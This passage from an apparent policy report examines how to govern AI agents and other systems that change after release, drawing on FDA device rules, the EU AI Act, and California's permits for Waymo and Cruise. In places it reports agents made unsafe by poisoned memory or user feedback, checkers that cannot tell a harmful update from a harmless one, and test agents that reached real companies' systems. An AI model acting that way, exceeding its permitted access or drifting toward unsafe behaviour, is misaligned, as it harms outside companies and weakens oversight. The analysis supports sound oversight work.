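Users also change their behaviour. Customers who discover that angry messages get refunds will write more of them, and the agent will then learn from those messages. *MemEvoBench* includes a simple version of this loop. Agents with misleading notes in memory answered three related questions in turn, storing each answer. Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 82% of the first questions and 81% of the third. When simulated users praised risky short cuts and complained about caution, the figures were 83% and 90%. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 84% to 81% without this feedback and from 85% to 89% with it. The planted notes explain why all the figures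 are so high, but the rates rose only with the feedback, which suggests that it is a bad idea to let an agent learn from customer ratings without supervision.

### From freezing to rollback

The strictest limit is to freeze the system. For an agent built on a language model, that means fixing the memory, tools and workflow as well as the weights. Test results then remain valid as long as customers and products resemble those in the tests.

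A slightly looser policy lets the deployed system collect data but not learn from it. Developers use the data to retrain a copy offline, then test the copy and release it as a new version. An older proposal with a similar aim, called sandbox learning, treated an agent as safe if people could predict its behaviour, including how learning would change it. Most people expect an agent that has learned something to still solve every problem it could solve before. When learning happens offline, developers can check that it can before anyone relies on the new version. They should compare the versions case by case, because an update that fixes 200 test cases and breaks 100 still raises the average score.

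Sandbox learning does not suit an agent that must apply what it learns almost immediately, such as a delivery robot that has just found a path blocked. But learning while working has its own dangers. When a planning program called Blackbox learned rules to guide its searches and applied them as it went along, it solved far fewer problems than before.

Developers can also let an agent change itself within stated limits. The refund agent might be allowed to reorder its questions but not to add a tool, and each new note or skill might have to pass a check. Mao and colleagues use one model to score every new skill for risk and another to delete the unsafe parts, which cannot add any text. Their system also retires skills that later prove harmful. On the agent OpenClaw, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also made the agent less useful there, because deleting an unsafe step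 sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed. A variant that tests each repaired skill on harmless work cut harm by 16.0 points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

Any such check is limited by the evidence it receives. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, imagine a robot in a sushi restaurant with two possible updates. Both get it to its destination in the same number of moves, but one knocks over the sushi on the way. Let r(u) be everything the checker sees about update u, here the score and the number of moves. If r(u) = r(v), then any rule g must give

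g(r(u)) = g(r(v))

The checker therefore has to accept both updates or reject both, whatever its threshold. The refund agent could have the same problem, because the notes "refund cracked items" and "refund cracked items after seeing a photograph" might earn the same customer ratings.

Duan and colleagues' method searches for an alternative update that gets identical results but behaves differently. It runs both updates from the same starting state and asks a language model which is riskier. If it finds no alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged. In a small simulated world, the share of runs in which safety got worse at some point during ten rounds of updates fell from 30.39% to 0.43%. The method did less well on memories for retail and airline service agents, where it rated a random harmful update as riskier than a random harmless one 82.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% when the model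 judged each update separately.

The loosest policy is to let the agent change, monitor it and roll back if something goes wrong. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every self-modification, marking the versions known to be safe and testing the rollback mechanism. Rollback repairs the agent but doesn't undo its past actions, so the shop still needs its daily limit on refunds. The last saved version may already contain the fault, since a bad skill can go unused for many tasks, so the shop should retest that version before restoring it.

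### Approving changes in advance

Medical-device regulators have turned the idea of stated limits into a formal procedure. In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 law, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change plan along with the device, and the manufacturer may then make the listed changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends three parts:

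- A description of the changes, which should be few, specific and possible to test.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the previous version, gives more detail on the tests. If a manufacturer cannot trace a change's failure to meet its pass mark to something unrelated, it must record the failure and not release the change. It should also compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. Otherwise, ten updates could each lose an acceptable one percentage point of accuracy and together lose ten.

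Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025), in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, work through an example for the FDA. An imaging system, used with a drug that patients take for the scan, highlights possible cancers as the doctor looks. Its change control plan allows retraining to make it faster, provided that its sensitivity (the share of real cancers it highlights) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it leaves unhighlighted) stay above set levels. The manufacturer retrains the system according to the protocol, makes it 20% faster and finds its accuracy statistically equivalent to before, so it can release this version without a new application. The manufacturer then wants to sell a version for use with a different dose of the drug. This change needs a new application because the plan does not mention doses.

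Showing that a version meets the pass marks can require a lot of data. Suppose the plan requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, and the faster version finds 364 of 400 cancers, or 91%. The manufacturer can be 95% confident only that the true sensitivity is above about 88.6%. If the measured sensitivity stayed at 91%, the manufacturer would need more than 2,200 cancers to show with the same confidence that the true sensitivity is above 90%.

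Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, quotes their view that low use may be a missed opportunity to improve devices, and that the barriers remain unidentified. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their devices.

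Predetermined change control plans are becoming more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. The manufacturers may have given the FDA these details privately, but hospitals cannot check them.

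The procedure suits a device with one job and a measurable error rate. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, asks how specific a plan can be for generative AI in mental health care, and what should limit its automatic updates. The same questions apply to the refund agent. A shop could easily write a plan to add garden furniture to the permitted products after 3,000 test cases without an error, but it would struggle to write one for an agent that learns to handle upset customers better, because nobody can list in advance what the agent might learn.

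### Planned changes and feedback loops in EU law

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. A provider that substantially modifies such a system has to put it through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

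This resembles the FDA's plan but prescribes less. The documentation must explain how the system will continue to comply, but the Act does not set out a protocol like the FDA's. The FDA also reviews each plan itself, whereas many providers under the Act assess their own systems. A vague plan is therefore more likely to pass in Europe.

Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. If a high-risk system allocated checks the way the shop's fraud software does, its provider could list "send more checks where records show more fraud" as a planned change and avoid a new assessment under Article 43(4). The provider would still have to break the feedback loop to comply with Article 15(4), for instance by adding random checks.

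### The cost of freezing

A frozen system still needs monitoring because its performance can decline when its input data change. Guerrieri notes that AI devices are sensitive to such changes and that the resulting loss of performance can be difficult to identify. For example, an image classifier may perform worse after a hospital buys a new scanner.

Freezing an agent also means giving up improvements, though these are not guaranteed. In Mao and colleagues' tests, saving skills made agents better at harmless work in 15 of the 21 combinations. In the other six it did not, so freezing the agent would not have made it worse at that work.

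Suppose a frozen refund agent mishandles 1% of cases at launch, and its error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points each month as products and policies change. Over a year the rate averages 2.1%. Monthly retraining keeps it near 1%, but one update in 20 has a fault that raises it to 20% until staff restore the previous version. If that takes a week, faulty updates add about 0.24 points to the average, and retraining is clearly better. If it takes the whole month, they add 0.95 points, and most of the advantage disappears. The case for letting a system change therefore depends heavily on how quickly its operator can detect a bad update.

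Where one bad update could do harm that no rollback can undo, an outdated system may still be the better choice.

The shop can avoid much of the problem by freezing the agent but not the information it looks up. Staff can edit the returns policy and the product list whenever they like, and rerun the test cases that depend on them. If the shop stops accepting returned mattresses, the agent can look that up instead of having to learn it from customers.

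## Permits that widen in stages: driverless cars

Before a driverless car carries any passengers, California limits where and how it may operate. The state then loosens the limits as the manufacturer produces evidence. Two companies have lost permissions there after an incident: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in November 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026).

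### Three permits

A manufacturer needs one permit to test with a driver, another to test without one and a third to deploy, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains. The details are in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. For an ordinary driverless car, the main requirements are:

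| Permit | What it limits | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver sits ready to take over, and the company may not charge for rides | Tests in controlled conditions resembling each intended domain, and a safety case |
| Testing without a driver | The car stays within its stated domain, has a link to remote staff and still earns no fares | 50,000 miles on public roads with a test driver, crash and failure records, and a safety case |
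| Deployment | The car stays within its stated domain | Normally another 50,000 miles without a driver, crash and breakdown records, and a safety case |

Heavy lorries need ten times as many miles as lighter vehicles at each step. The DMV approves deployment if the application is complete and the evidence satisfies the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the rules do not define this phrase.

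The manufacturer must also certify that the car is designed so that it cannot drive itself outside its operational design domain. If the police or fire service sends a message closing off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

The mileage requirements are modest. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would put the upper limit on the crash rate at 6 per 100,000 miles, about 32 times the human rate of reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock used. It would show almost nothing about the death rate, which they calculated would take 275 million miles to test. A fault that causes trouble every 5,000 miles will almost certainly appear within 50,000 miles, but one that causes trouble every million miles has only a 5% chance of appearing. The minimum is therefore useful mainly for catching frequent faults, and the DMV has to rely on the safety case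 and later reports for the rest.

A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). According to *Track 1A Decision*, a commissioner's proposed ruling (Baker, 2026), the company gets its DMV permit first and then applies to the CPUC for a passenger carrier's permit. The CPUC has pilot programmes, in which rides are free, and deployment programmes, in which the company may charge.

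### Widening the domain

A company with a deployment permit must apply again before its cars use a new type of road, enter a new area or drive at different hours. It must also reapply to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, add a new model of car or remove a listed restriction, such as one on bad weather. For ordinary cars, each application requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles across the intended operating conditions.

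Waymo has recently gone through this process. The DMV approved a much larger service area in 2025, and CPUC (2026) gave its approval on 14 August 2026. The area includes the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Waymo can choose to operate in a smaller area than the permit allows. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company said it would expand gradually and was concentrating on San Diego.

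The list of changes that need a new application does not include new versions of the driving software, and manufacturers must promise to update the software when safety requires it. California therefore controls where a car drives much more tightly than how its behaviour changes, whereas the FDA's predetermined change plans focus on the changes. If an update made a Waymo car worse at merging on a permitted street, the DMV would probably learn of it only from later incidents.

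### Cruise and the need for honest reports

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, shows how quickly an approval can go out of date. The CPUC authorised Cruise and Waymo to continue their services on 10 August 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over, a common safe fallback after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

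The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, 75 days after the CPUC's decision. The DMV said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the agency, Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this account.

A regulator that widens permits in stages needs to know what happened at each stage, and most of that information comes from the company seeking the next permit. California's older rules required companies to report less to the state just as their cars began to serve the public. According to a briefing by SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, companies had to report all crashes to the DMV under a testing permit but none under a deployment permit.

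Under the 2026 rules, companies must send the DMV the crash reports they already have to file with the federal regulator. They must also report their mileage every quarter, along with every case in which a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and needed a person to move it. The DMV needs the mileage to work out crash rates, since ten crashes in 100,000 miles is a rate 1,000 times higher than ten in 100 million.

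Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. Unless they gave the notice during a traffic stop, officers also send the DMV a copy, which gives the department a source that the company doesn't control. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information.

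### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo opened freeways to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (company figures, cited in Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In April and May 2026, some cars in Phoenix and the Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo temporarily restricted their driving and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (18 June). Such a recall can be a software update or a new restriction, so the cars need not go to a garage.

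The problem returned in the autumn. Recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (cited in Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

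On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The restriction applies to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working. The rules define such a hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete, so the department could act without waiting for an injury.

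Waymo then took its cars off freeways in all five areas, although the DMV has no authority in Phoenix, Miami or Austin. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led the company to halt freeway rides in California.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection, where a car had obeyed a police officer's signals until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had already finished updating the software for that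 problem on 6 November.

Each of the November recalls covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. That is about 600 more than in June, most likely because Waymo had added cars. Adding the figures for the three recalls would count most of the cars three times.

### Why the problem appeared after the domain had widened

Suppose a car meets a closed lane once every 10,000 freeway miles and mishandles one closure in ten, so it makes this mistake once every 100,000 miles. A test of 25,000 freeway miles, the minimum for a new type of road, has only a 22% chance of exposing the fault. A fleet that drives a million freeway miles a month would make the mistake about ten times a month. In this invented example, a company could meet the mileage requirement honestly and still not discover the fault until its cars were in service.

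A requirement based on closures would work better. To show that its cars mishandle fewer than 1% of closures, Waymo would need about 300 independent closures without a mistake. It could set up many of them on a test track, with different signs, cones and lighting, and simulate others. Staged closures would miss some oddities of real roadworks, but would provide far more relevant evidence than another 25,000 miles on open freeways.

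Under the rules, Waymo can get the restriction lifted by submitting data that show how it has corrected the problem. The rules do not define how much data is enough. Waymo may also request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force while the company waits.

The DMV should examine any proposed remedy carefully, because the June recall evidently did not solve the closed-lane problem. The federal regulator is also investigating whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. Most of the recorded violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update.

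The restriction is also much broader than the fault. The cars could presumably handle most freeway miles, and the danger was in closed lanes. But a rule that allowed freeways except where a lane was closed would have relied on the cars to recognise closures, which they had failed to do. Maps help with planned roadworks, but a crew can close a lane after the latest update. The DMV needed a limit the cars could follow reliably, and a car's map can show which roads are freeways.

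This left Waymo's service running on other roads. The DMV could have gone further, since the rules let it suspend any vehicle subject to an open federal recall of its driving system. The lane-closure recall has no permanent remedy and appears to cover the whole fleet, so the DMV could now take every Waymo car in California off the road. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists the narrower options, which include limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The DMV can also require a company to put test drivers back in the cars.

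A regulator that can narrow a permit can act earlier. If its only choices were to ignore eleven incidents without injuries or close a whole taxi service, it might reasonably wait for stronger evidence. Barring the cars from freeways makes some trips slower and moves them onto other streets, which have their own dangers, but it is much easier to decide on and reverse than closing the service.

### Waymo's crash record

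Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, the service prevents a great deal of harm, and banning it entirely could lead to more deaths. But the figure comes from the company, and its strength as evidence depends on how many crashes it is based on and which human driving it uses for comparison.

Serious crashes are rare, so even a long record may contain only a few. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same miles and the driverless cars had two. That is a 95% reduction, but a count that small could easily have been higher or lower by chance. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 82% to 99%. With 20 crashes against an expected 400, the interval narrows to between 92% and 97%. Even the low end of either range would be a large improvement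 on human driving.

Differences in the roads driven can distort a comparison of crash rates between driverless cars and human drivers more than chance does. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.5 on freeways. A driverless car that was equally safe on each type of road, and did 40% of its driving on freeways, would have 1.4. Compared with human driving on city streets alone, it would wrongly appear 30% safer. A fair comparison weights the human figures by the roads the driverless cars used, and ideally by time of day and injury severity as well.

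An accurate comparison of crashes would still not have revealed the problem with closed lanes. By Waymo's account, none of the eleven incidents involved a collision, so they would have left its crash rate unchanged. The rate would also not count a case in which a road worker had to jump clear of a car. Waymo offered freeway rides in only some of its areas, so its record is probably weaker evidence about safety on freeways than on city streets. The company's claim about its average safety is therefore compatible with the DMV's claim about this hazard.

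Two federal agencies have opened investigations into a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. A single collision can't disprove an average crash rate, but investigating it may reveal a fault that the average doesn't show.

### What other learning agents lack

The shop could run its refund agent under a similar scheme. If it added fridges to the permitted products and the agent handled them badly, the shop could remove fridges from the list and let the agent continue with kettles. The order database records what each customer bought, so the payment system can enforce the limit as easily as a driverless car can avoid a freeway.

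Many other tasks have no boundary like that. A company may find that its agent gives bad advice to distressed customers, but it can't keep those customers away from the agent without a reliable way to recognise them. Freeways also have few entrances, so a car that isn't allowed on the ramps can't reach them, whereas an agent without an email tool may still be able to send messages through a web browser.

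Driving has a natural unit of exposure, the mile. Regulators can compare driverless cars with human drivers by crashes per million miles because people have counted crashes and miles for decades. An agent's tasks vary far more than miles do, so a rate of errors per task means little if one task is correcting a spelling mistake and the next is moving a company's savings. Most businesses also don't know how often their own staff make the same errors, so they have no human rate to compare with.

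Mistakes on the road are also easy to see. Other drivers, police officers and road workers can watch a car enter a closed lane, and Potter mentions a viral video of the attempt to pass the police roadblock. The rules let the DMV question a company about an incident the department learns of from a public website. When an agent leaks a file or approves a false claim, there may be no witness, and the company that runs the agent may be the only one able to find out. Agents therefore need stricter requirements for keeping records and letting outsiders inspect them.

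Waymo runs its own fleet and could take every car off the freeways within days. A company that hosts an agent on its own servers can withdraw a tool from all its customers almost as quickly. But a developer that lets people download a model's weights can widen access in stages without being able to reliably restrict the copies already downloaded, so the evidence for the model's safety needs to be much stronger before the first download.

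## Legal rules that bound AI systems before release

Few AI systems need the kind of permit a driverless car needs before release to the public, but lawmakers can limit a system in advance in other ways. They can attach duties to its declared purpose, allow supervised trials, require approval before release, or restrict where, when and against what it may act. All of these are open to the objections that regulators may know too little to set sensible limits and that companies may describe their products in whatever way subjects them to the looser ones.

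### Declared purpose

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These are either systems with a listed use, such as hiring, or safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts. The refund agent is in neither group, but if the shop used the same language model to rank job applicants, that system would normally be high-risk.

The provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must assess the risks of a high-risk system both when it is used for its intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains both definitions. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, technical documentation and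 sales material. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to review. A busy recruiter will predictably reject everyone below tenth place without reading their applications. The company has to assess that risk too, even if its manual tells recruiters to read every application.

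A declared purpose serves roughly the same function in law as an operational design domain does for a car, giving testers something definite to test. This approach suits general-purpose models poorly, because the same model can rank applicants, write a wedding speech or find flaws in software, and no developer can assess every use. The Act sets separate duties for the developers of such models, but a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one usually becomes its provider and must then assess a system whose training it knows little about.

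The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, specifies the help that the original provider owes in this situation, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid it. The new provider can still get help from a company whose model it builds into its system, because the Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and access the new provider needs.

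A system can also meet its intended purpose without being safe. Khlaaf gives the example of a driverless car that must move into the correct lane for a turn. The car could do this perfectly while forcing other drivers to brake. A separate safety requirement is therefore that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a set limit. Similarly, a hiring agent could produce exactly the shortlist its buyer wanted and still discriminate against older applicants.

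Relabelling is the more serious objection, since a provider's duties depend on a description it writes itself. Under the 2026 amendments, software used solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component, so a lift manufacturer might now call its door controller a convenience feature. But the amendments also close much of this gap, because a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component anyway.

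The EU's ban on "nudification" software, which took effect on 2 December 2026, depends even less on how a product is labelled. It covers systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if making such images is the system's purpose. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and its design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A provider could not avoid the ban by calling the product a swimwear try-on app.

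Lawmakers could write a similar test for agents, based on what an agent can readily do with the tools it ships with. Regulators would then have to test products instead of relying on marketing material. This would make the rule harder to evade, but it would require more of the knowledge that regulators are short of.

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements.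 Developers update agents often, so an agent's exemption may not last long, but companies and regulators will disagree about which updates are significant.

### Supervised trials

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product under limits agreed with a regulator. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions had them by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). The AI Act provides for sandboxes run by public authorities and lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox.

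| Stage | Regulatory sandbox | Real-world test outside a sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | The provider applies voluntarily | The provider submits a plan and needs the authority's approval |
| Plan | Provider and authority agree on aims, conditions, methods and a time limit | The plan states the aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring |
| Consent | The authority agrees on safeguards for any real-world testing | Participants give informed consent beforehand |
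| Supervision | The authority advises the provider and oversees the trial | Qualified people oversee the test, and the authority can inspect it |
| Exit | The authority writes an exit report | The test ends within six months, or a year if extended |

Start-ups and small companies can use at least the core services of a sandbox for free. A provider might seek only advice on what the law requires, or also have experts test its system for accuracy, bias and security. Buscemi and colleagues note that the provider remains liable for any harm. The provider can use the exit report as supporting evidence in a later audit, but the report is not a certificate.

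Under Article 60 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a test outside a sandbox counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, provided national law allows tacit approval. The provider must also register the test and have an establishment or legal representative in the EU. Participants can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This last condition is easy to meet when an agent recommends a shortlist but much harder when it sends emails to strangers.

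The consent rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, requires that participants receive clear information about the test's nature, its aims and any inconvenience to them. Their consent must also be freely given. Job applicants may doubt that they can refuse without hurting their chances, so the employer would need to offer an ordinary human review on equal terms. Bystanders, like the lorry driver in the Autopilot crash, are not asked for consent because they do not take part in the test.

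A trial answers the knowledge objection better than any other tool, because its purpose is to find things out under limits that make mistakes tolerable. But the evidence may be thin. If the hiring agent screens 600 consenting applicants without a serious error, its serious error rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 500 errors among 100,000 people. Even that limit assumes that the volunteers were typical and the testers noticed every mistake. The authority also has only 30 days to understand a plan and object to it, and an overworked authority may approve plans by failing to answer.

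The Act makes it difficult for a company to avoid these conditions by calling an ordinary launch a test. Supplying a system for use in the course of a commercial activity counts as making it available on the market even if it is free, so a free "research preview" for the public is still a release. A real-world test also counts as a release unless it meets all the conditions.

European countries have been slow to set up sandboxes. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites a count by the European Parliament's research service, which found that only Spain had one running in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans. Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems. Every country originally had to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027.

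The same law allows, but does not require, the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox for certain systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This could suit large developers' own agents, because the developers would otherwise have to find a national authority able to understand these systems.

### The research exemption

The AI Act contains two exemptions for research. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so a model that its developer intends to sell would not qualify. The second covers any research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except real-world testing.

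Legislators wrote in the recitals of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act that they wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid undermining research, and they applied the second exemption to product development too. The European Commission also describes research and prototyping before release as outside the Act. Exempting this work is sensible when it stays in a laboratory, but the agents in the 2026 incidents reached real companies' systems.

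The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that by mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

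The lawyers' argument has some support in the Act, which defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. A hacking exercise that reached the internet through a wrong setting does not fit that definition well, because its testers meant it to be a simulation and nobody was checking compliance.

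On the other hand, the exclusion of real-world testing would protect outsiders poorly if it depended on the tester's intent. If an agent deletes a company's records, the harm to the company is the same even if the developer thought the network was closed. When a developer deliberately gives an agent live internet access, the test is even harder to classify as laboratory work.

The second exemption also ends when a model goes on the market or into service. Some of Anthropic's milder incidents occurred during its own everyday use of Claude, which is hard to describe as testing before release. A company's own use of a system can count as putting it into service, but only if that use is in the EU, so a developer whose staff work in California may be able to argue that their use does not count.

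The accidental cases are harder to judge than either side suggests. Lawmakers could settle most of them by exempting a test only if the developer has verified that the agent cannot reach outside systems. Developers would then have a strong reason to check this before every run. It would also matter less whether a company called the work research, because an inspector could test the connection. The current exemption is only from the AI Act, so other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies to the research.

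### Limits on agents at the planning stage

Singapore's framework for agentic AI focuses on what an agent can access and do. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA asks organisations to judge how much damage an agent's mistakes could do and how likely those mistakes are. The damage depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data, its power to change records and whether its changes can be undone. The likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to outside systems.

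Organisations should then limit the agent in three respects at the planning stage:

- Its tools and data should be the minimum that the task requires.
- Its autonomy should be narrowed where possible by a set procedure that it has to follow.
- Its area of impact should be contained, for instance by running risky work in an isolated environment, with a way to take the agent offline.

IMDA prefers access controls to instructions in a prompt, and recommends more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a shop clerk can approve refunds of up to $50, the clerk should not be able to set up an agent that approves $500 refunds.

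In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos set its agent's limits by scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as diagnosing a failed connection between systems, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent may not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

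The scheme is sensible, but password resets are a questionable choice for the lowest tier. The company classes them as fully reversible, but if an impostor gets a reset, changing the password again will not recover whatever the impostor copied. The case study reports that the company saved $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rate, so it is a useful example of the method but weak evidence that the method works.

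Singapore's framework for agentic AI is not legally binding. The launch statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, presents it as guidance, and most of the framework's recommendations are things organisations "should consider". A business would not break the law just by ignoring it, though data protection and contract law would still apply.

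Guidance of this sort works well when regulators lack knowledge, because it lets the organisation that knows its own systems set the exact limits. Relabelling a system also does little to evade those limits, since an agent with a key to the payment system can move money whether its owner calls it an assistant or a research tool. But the organisation also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable without needing anyone else's agreement, and the customers who bear some of that risk have no say.

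A government could make part of the framework binding by requiring each deployer to keep a written list of its agent's tools and spending limits, and to show that software enforces them. It would not have to set a refund cap for every shop, and an inspector could check compliance without having to predict the agent's behaviour.

### Approval by a regulator

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

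| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | At which step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | The government, with a new Commerce regulator | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | When the government finds a model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The same | Evaluations | Before the release of an advanced model, which needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The same, with government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluations and what those evaluators learn on site | Potentially during development, through limits on how fast capabilities grow |

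A model whose dangers are unclear will probably be released if the government can only block models, because officials have to make the case against it. If the developer needs approval, the same uncertainty can prevent release. The MONITOR Act requires approval, so it is closer to the argument for setting bounds first, but it also carries more risk of holding back a model that would have done mostly good.

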